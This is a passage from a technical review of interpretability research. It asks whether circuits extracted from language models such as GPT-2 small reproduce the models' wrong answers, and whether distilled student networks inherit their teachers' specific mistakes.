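Zhang and colleagues extracted the indirect object circuits from 13,000 prompts, of which the model answered 135 incorrectly. A component that matters only for errors therefore had little effect on the average divergence.

The rarity of errors cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap also appears where errors are common. In the *MIB* discovery data, errors made up between 4.9% and 41.1% of prompts. For Gemma on ARC-Challenge, they made up 38.4%, and the circuit with 1% of the connections still had a gap of 26 points.

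In a follow-up with ACDC on indirect objects, Zhang and colleagues also changed the discovery data and its weighting. The original circuits had an average error agreement of 9.3% and a correct agreement of 98.7%. When errors received half the weight in the KL target, error agreement rose to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell to 91.0%. When the discovery set consisted of 500 errors and 500 correct prompts, error agreement was 44.2% and correct agreement was 91.4%. This second change also added more distinct errors, so its effect can't be attributed to the higher proportion of errors alone.

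Both remedies lower overall agreement because the model answers far more prompts correctly than incorrectly. On 100,000 ordinary prompts, a circuit found with reweighting would reproduce about 245 more of GPT-2 small's errors but about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers, and overall agreement would fall from about 98% to 91%. Giving errors more weight helps a method find what a circuit is missing, but the resulting circuit describes the model's usual behaviour less accurately.

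### Errors have small margins

In many errors, the model scores the wrong answer only slightly above another answer, so even a small disturbance from ablation can change the result. If this explains the gap, a circuit should fail just as often to reproduce correct answers with equally small margins.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired the full model's errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 of the errors' margins, using each correct answer only once, and compared agreement within the pairs. They found matches for 805 of the 884 indirect object errors and all but two of the 3,536 Python errors.

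| Circuit and ablation | Gap before matching | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, manual, mean | 84.3 | 94.9% | 14.8% | 80.1 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG, mean | 57.4 | 81.9% | 42.4% | 39.5 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG, resample | 46.4 | 73.4% | 51.8% | 21.6 |
| Python, manual, mean | 41.3 | 72.9% | 35.8% | 37.1 |
| Python, EAP-IG, mean | −3.8 | 56.7% | 69.4% | −12.6 |

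Small margins explain part of the gap for EAP-IG but very little for the manual circuit. All twelve combinations of circuit and ablation on the indirect object task still had a positive gap after matching, ranging from 21.6 to 88.2 points.

In the matched figures, the manual circuit under mean ablation also systematically favours the right name. It reversed 5% of narrow wins for the right name and 85% of narrow wins for the wrong one, whereas random noise should reverse both about equally often. One would expect this if the circuit contained the model's general preference for the right name but lacked whatever overrides that preference on particular prompts.

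On the science questions, margins matter more. For Llama on ARC-Challenge with 2% of the connections, correct agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but 46.7% on the matched ones, lower than the error agreement of 54.9%. The original gap of 25 points is therefore weak evidence about errors as such. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, by contrast, gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points remained after matching when the circuits had 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections. Gemma's circuits on this task had the second-lowest CMD of the six *MIB* settings, at 0.04, so a small average distance from the full model did not guarantee that they reproduced its errors. Matching provides little evidence about subtraction, because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable partner.

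*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's own preference was weak, and it recommends more leniency towards such prompts. A changed answer is therefore not necessarily a serious failure, but error agreement counts a reversed near-tie as a complete one. This is a good reason to report matched figures alongside the raw ones, though it does not explain gaps that remain after matching.

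### The replacement values are at fault

Ablation gives the circuit artificial inputs, which might change its answers even if the circuit contains everything that causes the errors. The choice of ablation makes a large difference. The manual indirect object circuit repeats 40.6% of the model's errors under resampling and 10.0% under optimal ablation.

These results are evidence against replacement damage being the main cause. Optimal ablation does less damage than the other methods, so it should reproduce more of the model's errors if damage were hiding them. For the manual and ACDC circuits, it instead gave the lowest error agreement of the three methods, along with nearly perfect correct agreement. Edge Pruning and EAP-IG improved slightly over mean ablation, by 3.8 and 2.3 points. However, the learned constants reflect an average over prompts, almost all of which the model answers correctly,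 so they may suit successes better than failures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried replacement values based on the model's errors. Both the mean and resample versions raised error agreement on the indirect object task. But adding a constant to the logit of the subject's name reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. The error-based replacements may therefore have done little more than make the circuit more likely to output the wrong name in general.

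Geng and colleagues found that restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough to correct the order in 60 of the 100 cases where a faithfulness score had ranked the worse of two circuits higher. The restored signals came from the intact model, so they both removed a misleading replacement and supplied the output of an omitted component. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and Geng and colleagues suggest that some of the omitted components may belong in the circuit.

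### Corrections to the output

A circuit may also have the right information but a distorted preference among the answers, which a correction to its final logits could repair. On ARC-Challenge, Zhang and colleagues took a Qwen circuit with 2% of the model's connections and fitted a constant adjustment to the logit of each answer option. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%.

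This correction improved both figures, so part of that circuit's poor performance came from a general bias towards certain options. But the correction is added from outside and does not show which part of the network normally prevents the bias.

Output corrections worked less well on the indirect object task. Zhang and colleagues could make a circuit wrong as often as the full model, but not consistently on the same prompts. Stronger corrections increased the overlap in errors, but the circuit then gave fewer correct answers. Restoring omitted attention heads to the manual circuit worked far better. It raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 points. Missing components are therefore the best supported of the explanations that Zhang and colleagues tested for this circuit.

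### How far the results apply

The most detailed results come from GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, both tiny by current standards. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters. All their tasks have single-token answers, which they selected from a fixed list. They could test subtraction only on Llama because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits. We don't yet know whether circuits reproduce errors in longer answers, where a model can go wrong at any of several steps.

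The indirect object task has the largest gap, but its errors are the least informative. The wrong answer is always the subject, so a circuit that gives it because a component is missing scores the same as one that gives it for the same reason as the full model. The Python and science tasks provide stronger evidence about particular wrong answers, and their gaps are smaller and sometimes reversed.

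The reported intervals reflect uncertainty about the prompts but not about the circuits, which may differ if a discovery method is run again. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds, the circuits had almost the same KL divergence from GPT-2 small, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of the connections found in either. Zhang and colleagues averaged Edge Pruning's results over three seeds, but their figures for the other methods on the first two tasks are for individual circuits and could change with another discovery sample.

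### Reporting results at several sizes

Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring agreement over a range of circuit sizes, because a gap at one size could be due to the choice of size. Researchers should fix the sizes before the final test, state what they are counting, such as heads or connections, and plot correct agreement and error agreement as separate curves. A published circuit that exists at only one size gives a single point for each measure.

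Both curves must reach 100% when the circuit includes the entire network, so the useful comparison is how early each one rises. If correct agreement is high with 1% of the connections and error agreement only catches up at 50%, the small circuit may explain how the model succeeds, but a person could not use it to diagnose a failure. Zhang and colleagues also include the empty circuit as a control. Any agreement at that point comes from the replacement values and the rest of the setup, not the circuit.

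One proposal is to add the shared failure rate for tasks with more than two answers. The EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation failed to repeat 30.6% of the model's errors under mean ablation. The shared failure rate would show how many of these errors the circuit corrected and how many it replaced with a different mistake. A correction suggests that the circuit lacks something that caused the full model's error, while a new mistake may mean that the circuit has lost information needed for the task.

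## Finding the omitted parts that cause the errors

The manual circuit for indirect objects repeats few of GPT-2 small's errors, so Zhang and colleagues searched for missing attention heads that would bring the errors back. They then intervened on those heads to learn how the heads make the model choose the wrong name.

### How a head selects a name

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with vectors called keys, one for each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies information from it. A head can therefore switch its attention from one name to another because its query or a key has changed.

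In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the Name Movers work at the last position of the prompt and put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the same position and read from the second mention of the subject. Their output changes the Name Movers' queries so that the Name Movers attend less to the subject.

GPT-2 small wrongly ranks Courtney above Sara on the prompt about Sara, Courtney and the bone. The circuit alone answers Sara, so it must be missing something that pushes the full model towards Courtney. The missing part could be a head that is already in the circuit, because the circuit keeps each head only at particular positions and ablates it everywhere else.

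### The search for missing heads

Zhang and colleagues defined positions by 25 rules, such as "the recipient's name" or a fixed distance from the end of the prompt. With 144 heads, there are 3,600 combinations of head and position. The circuit already included 26, which left 3,574 candidates.

There are far too many possible sets of candidates to test, so they used a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best addition it can find. At each step, gradients estimated which candidates would help most on 42,584 training prompts, including 463 errors. The search then ran the circuit with the leading candidates added one at a time, in pairs and in groups of up to 16, and kept the version with the highest score:

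$$J(C)=A_{\text{err}}(C)-8\,[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0)-A_{\text{ok}}(C)-0.005]_+-\lambda P(C)$$

Here $C_0$ is the published circuit, $C$ is the extended one, and $P$ is the average number of extra head outputs per prompt. $[z]_+$ means $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards error agreement. The second has no effect until correct agreement falls by more than half a percentage point, after which each further point lost cancels eight points of error agreement. The last term penalises size. Zhang and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.0005 and 0.002, so each extra output had to add at least 0.05 or 0.2 points of error agreement to be worth including.

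They chose the final version using 17,416 other prompts, with pairs of names that did not occur in training. They looked for the smallest extension that kept at least 90% of the best improvement, then removed any unnecessary additions. This left 63 added rules. The extended circuit has 89 of the 3,600 combinations (2.5%), more than three times as many as the published circuit.

### Results on held-out prompts

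The final test used 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Errors repeated, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 32 |
| With a bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 46 |
| With random additions | 17.3% to 41.3%, median 29.3% | 39 to 93, median 66 |
| With the 63 selected rules | 75.1% | 169 |

The random extensions are a necessary control because the full model makes all 225 errors, so restoring enough of it will eventually reproduce them, whichever heads are restored first. Zhang and colleagues matched the random extensions to the selected one in structure. The random extensions had a median error agreement about twice that of the published circuit, but the best one repeated only 93 errors.

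To test whether the added heads merely make the circuit name the subject more often, Zhang and colleagues added a constant bias to the subject's logit. They set its size so that the biased circuit lost as many correct answers as the extended one, and correct agreement was 98.93% for both. The bias brought back 14 errors, compared with 137 for the 63 rules. The selected heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

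Correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points from 99.34%, or 106 prompts. Overall agreement with the model therefore rose only slightly, from 98.6% to 98.7%. Error consistency, calculated from the same counts, rose from about 0.14 to 0.50. The extended circuit still predicts GPT-2 small's failures poorly, because the full model is right on about 276 of the roughly 445 prompts where the circuit outputs the subject.

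The extension may also reduce correct agreement by more than the main test indicates. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set. If the gain on errors stayed the same, the extension would lose more agreements than it gained.

The search used mean ablation, but the extension also improved agreement under resample ablation, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. The rise in correct agreement suggests that the extension did more than make the circuit name the subject more often, since that alone would have lost correct answers.

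### Object words that weaken subject inhibition

Zhang and colleagues next examined the 137 recovered errors using path patching, which copies a component's activity from one run into another along a chosen route only, so that its other effects stay the same. They ran the published and extended circuits on each prompt and isolated the difference in what the S-Inhibition heads wrote after reading the subject's second mention. When they passed this difference to the Name Movers' queries in the published circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The published circuit's existing heads can therefore produce most of these errors when the S-Inhibition heads send a different signal.

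The different signal comes partly from the object being given. Some of the added heads retrieve information from the object word. Zhang and colleagues ran the extended circuit on the original prompts, such as the one about the bone, but replaced that information with what the heads would have retrieved if the word had been "snack". The attention weights at the replaced outputs stayed the same. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the output of the S-Inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so in those cases the object word must have acted through subject inhibition. The other 39 corrections remained, so the object also has an effect by some other route.

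This fits the guess by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that omitted components respond to certain gifts, but it does not identify which property of the word matters. The experiment used only one replacement word. Something about "bone" may push the model toward the wrong answer, or something about "snack" may push it toward the recipient. Because many of the model's errors are near-ties, either effect could restore the right answer even if it were small.

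### Early heads that make the correct name harder to retrieve

The other cause that Zhang and colleagues traced involves five heads in the first layer, which the extension restores at the position of the correct name. Their output changes how the network represents that name, which changes the keys that later heads use to find it. The Name Movers then retrieve the correct name less, which favours the subject. The Negative Name Movers retrieve it more, which also favours the subject because these heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

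To test this, Zhang and colleagues copied the Name Movers' keys at the correct name from the extended circuit into the published one. The published circuit then made the model's error on 35 of the 137 prompts. Copying the keys at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none of the errors, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance to the keys would have had the same effect.

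Wang and colleagues had not examined this route. They reasoned that because the correct name comes early in the prompt, its keys probably contain little task-specific information, so they concentrated on the queries. That focus was sensible for explaining how the model usually succeeds. Two of the five restored heads were already in their circuit, but only at the subject's second mention, where they help detect that a name has occurred twice.

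Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, each change alone must produce the wrong name on at least 18 prompts. Those errors may have no single cause. Another 56 of the model's 225 errors remain unexplained, because the extended circuit doesn't repeat them. All three patching results also describe what happens inside the circuits, where most heads have average activity. Changing "bone" to "snack" in the prompt itself would show whether the intact model responds in the same way.

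### Arithmetic by many simple rules

Other researchers have studied errors for which there are many possible wrong answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each apply a rough rule, rather than on a general method of subtraction or a memorised table of answers. One neuron, for instance, activates when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but the correct number, 158, satisfies many of them and so receives the most support.

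Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts, so these neurons contribute to correct answers. But the experiment created new errors on prompts that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, so it did not show what causes the errors the intact model makes.

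Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons matched the failed prompts than the successful ones, which counted against their first suspicion that too few rules applied to the failed prompts. They then added up how much all the relevant neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, and found that the total was slightly lower on the failed prompts. This is a plausible reason for the model to miss the correct answer, but it does not explain why the model gave a particular wrong one. If the model answers 168 when the correct answer is 158, an explanation of the error would have to show that the same neurons raised the logit of 168 more than that of 158. They measured the neurons' effect only on the correct answer, and they found their circuit using only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

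*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) repaired failures that depended on whether a problem was written in symbols, words or code. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from a matching run in another format corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The paper concludes that the formats use the same circuit in different states. But activity from a successful run may already contain the correct answer, in which case copying it would repair the output whatever had gone wrong.

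### Unbalanced parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on completing a line of Python with one to four closing parentheses. Each of these strings was a single token, so a model could give any of three wrong counts. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two parentheses. The four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

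Rai and colleagues converted each component's output directly into logits to see which of the four tokens it favoured. Most components that were accurate at all were accurate for only one number of parentheses. A few were much more reliable, and one head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. The researchers concluded that models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones, not because the models lack a way to find the answer.

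*Failure by Interference* tests this by multiplying the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four parentheses. The correct information was clearly available in the model, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the unreliable components caused the errors, because strengthening heads that favour the right answer should help no matter what is working against it. A more direct test would check whether the unreliable components together favour the same wrong number of parentheses as the full model. The paper reports accuracy gains, but not whether its account reproduces particular wrong answers.

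Two further results complicate the explanation. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so a successful repair does not identify a unique set of responsible heads. The method also failed for GPT-2 Small on lines that needed four parentheses, though it worked for GPT-2 Medium, whose heads looked about as reliable. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference.

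### Checking a sum without recalculating it

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines why small language models overlook mistakes in arithmetic that they can do themselves. The models read a short solution to a word problem and judged whether it was valid. The mistake could be in the calculation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), in the final answer, or in both ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

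In the circuits for this task, the researchers found "consistency heads", which attend strongly when the digits of the calculated result and the final answer match. A model that relied on these heads would notice when the two numbers differed but miss the mistake when both were wrong in the same way, and the models did fail like this. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the flawed and the correct version of a problem in about 60% of pairs when only one number was wrong, but in 12% when the same wrong number appeared twice.

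Interventions supported the explanation. In a prompt with the same wrong number in both places, the researchers replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a prompt where the numbers differed. After comparing the results with those for six random heads, they concluded that a few consistency heads can control the model's verdict. They also found that the correct sum can be read from the network's activity only in later layers, after the middle layers have compared the digits. Copying activity from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

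Of these three accounts, this one comes closest to explaining the errors, because it predicts what kind of prompt the models should fail on and in which direction. But there are effectively only two verdicts, so a wrong one contains little information. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found their circuits using pairs that the models judged correctly. Running a circuit alone on the repeated errors would show whether it wrongly accepts the same solutions as the full model.

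### Repairing an error and reproducing it

Most of these experiments turned wrong answers into right ones. This is useful in practice, but it does not test whether a proposed mechanism makes the original mistake when it is run. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) states that an intervention that lowers the error rate at some stage shows that the system is sensitive to that intervention, but does not show that the stage is the only root cause.

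*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "error circuit" as a small set of units whose suppression corrects a model's failures without disturbing its correct answers. Retraining only the weights of one such set, 1.40% of the units considered, raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 6.0% to 75.5%. But the search chose those units because switching them off improved the answers, so they may have produced the mistakes or may only be a convenient place to override them. Error agreement cannot be computed for this kind of circuit, because it is a set of units to remove from the full model rather than a simplified model that can be run.

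A repair can also show that a model had the information it needed. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight noun-action pairs and asked for the action that belonged to one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier reading its internal activity could still find the correct action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Pushing the activity towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, while a push of the same size in a random direction repaired fewer errors. This suggests that the models often had the correct pairing but didn't use it. It doesn't explain why they gave a particular wrong action instead.

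Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went further on a similar task by building a model of the mechanism that predicts the whole distribution of answers. After reading a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model must say who loves pie. It can use the position of the clause, look for the clause that contains "pie", or follow a direct pointer to "Ann". In the middle of a list of 20 clauses, the position signal blurs across neighbouring clauses, so a wrong answer should often come from a clause near the right one. A combination of the three mechanisms matched the language models' next-token distributions with 95% agreement. The researchers averaged that figure over runs in which they had altered the models' activity, so it does not measure error agreement on the models' ordinary mistakes, but the same approach could be used to do so.

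### Why reproducing an error is necessary but not sufficient

If a circuit outputs "Sara" where GPT-2 small outputs "Courtney", either something outside the circuit influenced the model's output or the ablation disturbed the circuit. The circuit does not explain the error until a researcher finds out which one happened. Zhang and colleagues call exact error reproduction a necessary test in this sense.

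Passing the test is not sufficient, since a circuit may answer "Courtney" only because it lacks some of the heads that steer it away from the subject. The bias control rules this out as a general explanation for the 137 recovered errors, but not for each individual error.

A circuit can also reproduce every answer and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, each sufficient to produce the output. A researcher who found only one would match the model on every prompt, including its mistakes, but miss half the mechanism. They therefore proposed removing the same components from both the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. Their circuit passed when they removed components at random or by type. But a targeted search found removals after which the circuit's average logit difference was 3.09 away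 from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference. Nobody has reported this test for the extended circuit's errors.

An exact match also doesn't establish what a circuit is doing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits could replicate a model's behaviour without errors, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

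Interventions can narrow the possibilities if adding the suspected signal to a run that succeeds produces the model's particular wrong answer, and removing it from a run that fails restores the right one. Zhang and colleagues did both for the object words, though in different circuits. An explanation gains more support if it also predicts new failures, as the one based on the consistency heads did. For GPT-2 small, a researcher could measure how different object words affect the S-Inhibition heads, predict which gifts should lead the model to name the giver, and test the intact model on prompts with those gifts.

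## Distilled students compared with control students

A circuit consists of the full model's own components, but a distilled student is a separate network that has to learn the task. When it gives the same answer as its teacher, it may have copied the teacher or just learned the same task, often from the same data. Distillation also tends to make students more accurate, and accurate networks agree more with any good teacher. A control student, trained in a similar way but without this particular teacher, is used to measure how much agreement would occur anyway. Any extra agreement in the distilled student is evidence of imitation.

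### A second student from another teacher

Stanton and colleagues used a control of this kind in 2021. They distilled one student from the teacher under study and another, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher. They then measured how often each student agreed with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with it nearly as much as the first student did. In those cases, most of the agreement came from general competence rather than from imitating the first teacher.

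Fidelity was also low in absolute terms, even in self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. When Stanton and colleagues self-distilled ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories), the student agreed with the teacher on less than 80% of the test set, however many synthetic pictures they added. Fidelity was high for a smaller network that recognised handwritten digits. Its teacher had trained on only 200 pictures and was about 85% accurate, and a student that saw the teacher's outputs on several hundred thousand pictures agreed with it on over 99% of the test set.

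The student may have seen too few of the teacher's answers to learn how the teacher behaves on other inputs. More varied training pictures helped only a little. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best way of altering the pictures gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature.

The larger problem was optimisation, because students often failed to match the teacher even on the pictures they trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched its teacher on 79% of training pictures after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student perfect agreement, but training did not find them. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher weights or less, training led to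 a different and worse solution. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference to test agreement, which was about 77% either way.

### Two controls and 4,189 networks

Low overall fidelity leaves open which of the teacher's answers a student copies. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, addressed this by training 4,189 networks on pictures, sounds and text. They compared distilled students with two controls:

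- **Independent training.** This control learns from the true labels alone. In self-distillation it starts from the same random weights as the teacher but sees the training examples in a different order.
- **Uniform target.** This control keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every answer. It shows how much a student gains just from a training target that discourages overconfidence, with no information from a teacher.

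Most settings used three teachers and ten students per teacher for each condition. The repetition matters because a single student could beat a single control by luck. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that even students distilled separately from the same teacher differ substantially.

Mason-Williams and colleagues say that a student has acquired knowledge from its teacher only if it is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are, on most of their similarity measures. They then split the extra agreement by whether the teacher was right:

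$$\Delta_{\text{ok}}=A_{\text{ok}}(\text{student})-A_{\text{ok}}(\text{control}) \qquad \Delta_{\text{err}}=A_{\text{err}}(\text{student})-A_{\text{err}}(\text{control})$$

If $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{ok}}$, they call the transfer negatively asymmetric.

The clearest comparison uses self-distillation with ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The first teachers classified 99.98% of the training pictures correctly, but only about 61% of the test pictures. With 90% of the loss devoted to imitation ($\alpha=0.9$), a student matched its teacher on 84.9% of test pictures, compared with 84.7% for the independently trained control. The student's error agreement with its teacher was only about 0.2 points higher than the best control's.

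The researchers then trained new teachers on randomly altered pictures. This lowered the teachers' training accuracy to 84% and raised their test accuracy to about 64%. Students of these teachers had error agreement about 12 points above the best control, but the gain in correct agreement was much smaller. The next table gives the overall results for one of the new teachers.

| Training | Same answer as teacher | Accuracy |
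|---|---|---|
| Independent control | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Uniform target, $\alpha=0.1$ | 80.5% | 64.6% |
| Uniform target, $\alpha=0.5$ | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.1$ | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.5$ | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.9$ | 86.4% | 64.2% |

The most accurate network was trained on a uniform target and agreed with the teacher less than the independent control did. Higher accuracy after distillation is therefore not evidence that the student learned anything specific from its teacher. However, distillation did better than the uniform target on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 student learned from a stronger ResNet-50. The best distilled students were 70.3% accurate, compared with 68.4% for the best student trained on a uniform target and 68.0% for the independent control.

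#### Why the teacher's training errors matter

The loss function explains why the altered pictures made such a difference. At temperature 1, the loss on a training item is lowest when the student gives each answer the probability

$$p_{\text{student}}=\alpha\,p_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer 0.7 and the correct answer 0.2. At $\alpha=0.9$, the student's targets are 0.63 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the correct one, so the loss rewards the student for making the teacher's mistake. At $\alpha=0.1$, the targets are 0.07 and 0.92.

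A teacher that has memorised its training labels gives targets almost identical to those labels, so the student can learn little else from it. The teachers trained on altered pictures disagreed with the labels on 16% of their training pictures. The results for three teachers on photographs of house numbers fit this account. The teacher with the highest training loss passed on the most, and the one with the lowest passed on almost nothing.

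Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same asymmetry in sound and text. The largest gain in error agreement for text was 10 points, in Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Its gain in correct agreement was just over 2 points. The asymmetry also appeared when students were trained to match a teacher's internal activity as well as its answers. But a ResNet-18 student on TinyImageNet acquired almost nothing from a ResNet-50 teacher that had memorised its training labels.

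### Less room to gain on correct answers

Control students already match most of the teacher's correct answers, so distilled students have less room to improve on those than on the teacher's errors. A larger gain in agreement on errors therefore does not necessarily mean that distilled students copy errors more readily than correct answers.

Suppose a teacher is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A control student gives the same answer on 855 of those (95%) and repeats 45 of the teacher's 100 errors. A distilled student answers as the control does, except that it copies the teacher on one in five of the questions where the control and teacher differ, whether the teacher is right or wrong.

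| | Control differs on | Student copies | Agreement rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right (900) | 45 | 9 | from 95% to 96% |
| Teacher wrong (100) | 55 | 11 | from 45% to 56% |

The gain is 1 point on correct answers and 11 points on errors, although the student copied both at the same rate. A student that copies a share $p$ of the answers on which the control differs from the full model gains $\Delta=p\,(1-A_{\text{control}})$. Dividing each gain by $1-A_{\text{control}}$ gives the share of the gap that distillation closed, which is 20% in both rows.

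#### What the TinyImageNet results allow

Mason-Williams and colleagues plot gains over the best control, but not the control's own agreement in each group. Their tables of accuracy and overall agreement still narrow the range that agreement could fall in. Out of 10,000 pictures, the teacher in the table above was right on 6,388 and the independent control on about 6,400. The two gave different answers on 1,960.

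Let $m$ be the number of pictures that the teacher got right and the control got wrong. The control got 12 more pictures right overall, so it got $m+12$ pictures right that the teacher got wrong. The two models disagree on all of these pictures, so $2m+12$ cannot exceed 1,960, and $m$ is at most 974. The objection is therefore right that the room for gains was unequal, since the control left at most 15 points to gain on the teacher's correct answers and at least 27 on the teacher's errors.

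Whether that explains the whole asymmetry depends on the value of $m$. The distilled student disagreed with the teacher on 1,360 pictures, 600 fewer than the control. A 12-point rise in error agreement accounts for about 433 of those 600, leaving about 167, or 2.6 points, for correct answers. (These numbers are approximate because the 12 points are relative to whichever control scored highest.) Distillation would then have closed the following share of each gap.

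| If the control's correct agreement was | Gap closed on correct answers | Gap closed on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22% | 36% |
| 91.5% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 52% | 26% |

All three cases fit the published figures. The student took on more of the teacher's errors than of its correct answers, by about 433 to 167, but the data don't show whether it was more likely to copy any given error than any given correct answer. Publishing the control's correct agreement and error agreement separately would show whether it was.

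An experiment on temperature suggests that room to gain is not the whole explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues distilled Nano-GPT into a model half as wide at three temperatures and compared each student with the same independent control. The largest gains in agreement were 1.85 points on correct answers and 6.32 on errors at temperature 1, 0.85 and 3.80 at temperature 2, and 0.11 and 2.20 at temperature 4. If students copied correct answers and errors at equal rates, the ratio of the error gain to the correct-answer gain should have stayed roughly constant, but it rose from 3.4 to 20. The students may have copied errors more readily than correct answers. Another possible reason is that the students at temperature 4 were slightly less accurate than the control, which would limit their agreement on correct answers either way.

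Their result on student size is less informative. As they widened the student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the gain in correct agreement grew by a factor of about 2.4 and the gain in error agreement by a factor of more than five. Wider controls probably also match more of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves less room for a gain in correct agreement.

The choice of control can also change the result. On recordings of city sounds, a control trained with a uniform target and $\alpha=0.9$ was only 58.5% accurate, compared with 79.5% for independent training. A control this inaccurate shares many of the teacher's errors by chance, which hides some of what the distilled student copied. The asymmetry was clearer without this control.

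### Tracing mistakes to the student's own teacher

Neither of these controls learned from another trained teacher, so some of the extra agreement might come from learning from any good teacher's probabilities rather than from this particular teacher's. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) compares individual mistakes using a control that did learn from another teacher.

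Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and a tagger estimates the probability that a jet came from a top quark. The experiments need taggers that run with little compute, which makes distillation attractive. Agarwal and colleagues distilled six teachers into five kinds of student with about 200,000 parameters each. They used the same loss for all 30 teacher-student pairs, with 70% of the weight on imitating the teacher, and trained three students per pair. As controls, they trained the same five networks on labels alone.

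The comparison used 400,000 test jets, about half of them from top quarks. Each tagger's threshold was set to accept half the top-quark jets. A mistake was any background jet, meaning one from a lighter quark or a gluon, that the tagger also accepted. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the control did. The KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's was also lower for the distilled student in every pair, by more than half on average.

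Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the shared mistakes came from the particular teacher by looking at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had. The difficulty of the jet cannot explain this, because the comparison changes only the teacher, not the jets or the kind of student. This is the strongest evidence here that students inherit specific mistakes. However, the task has only two possible answers, so a shared mistake is weaker evidence than a shared wrong answer would be in a task with hundreds.

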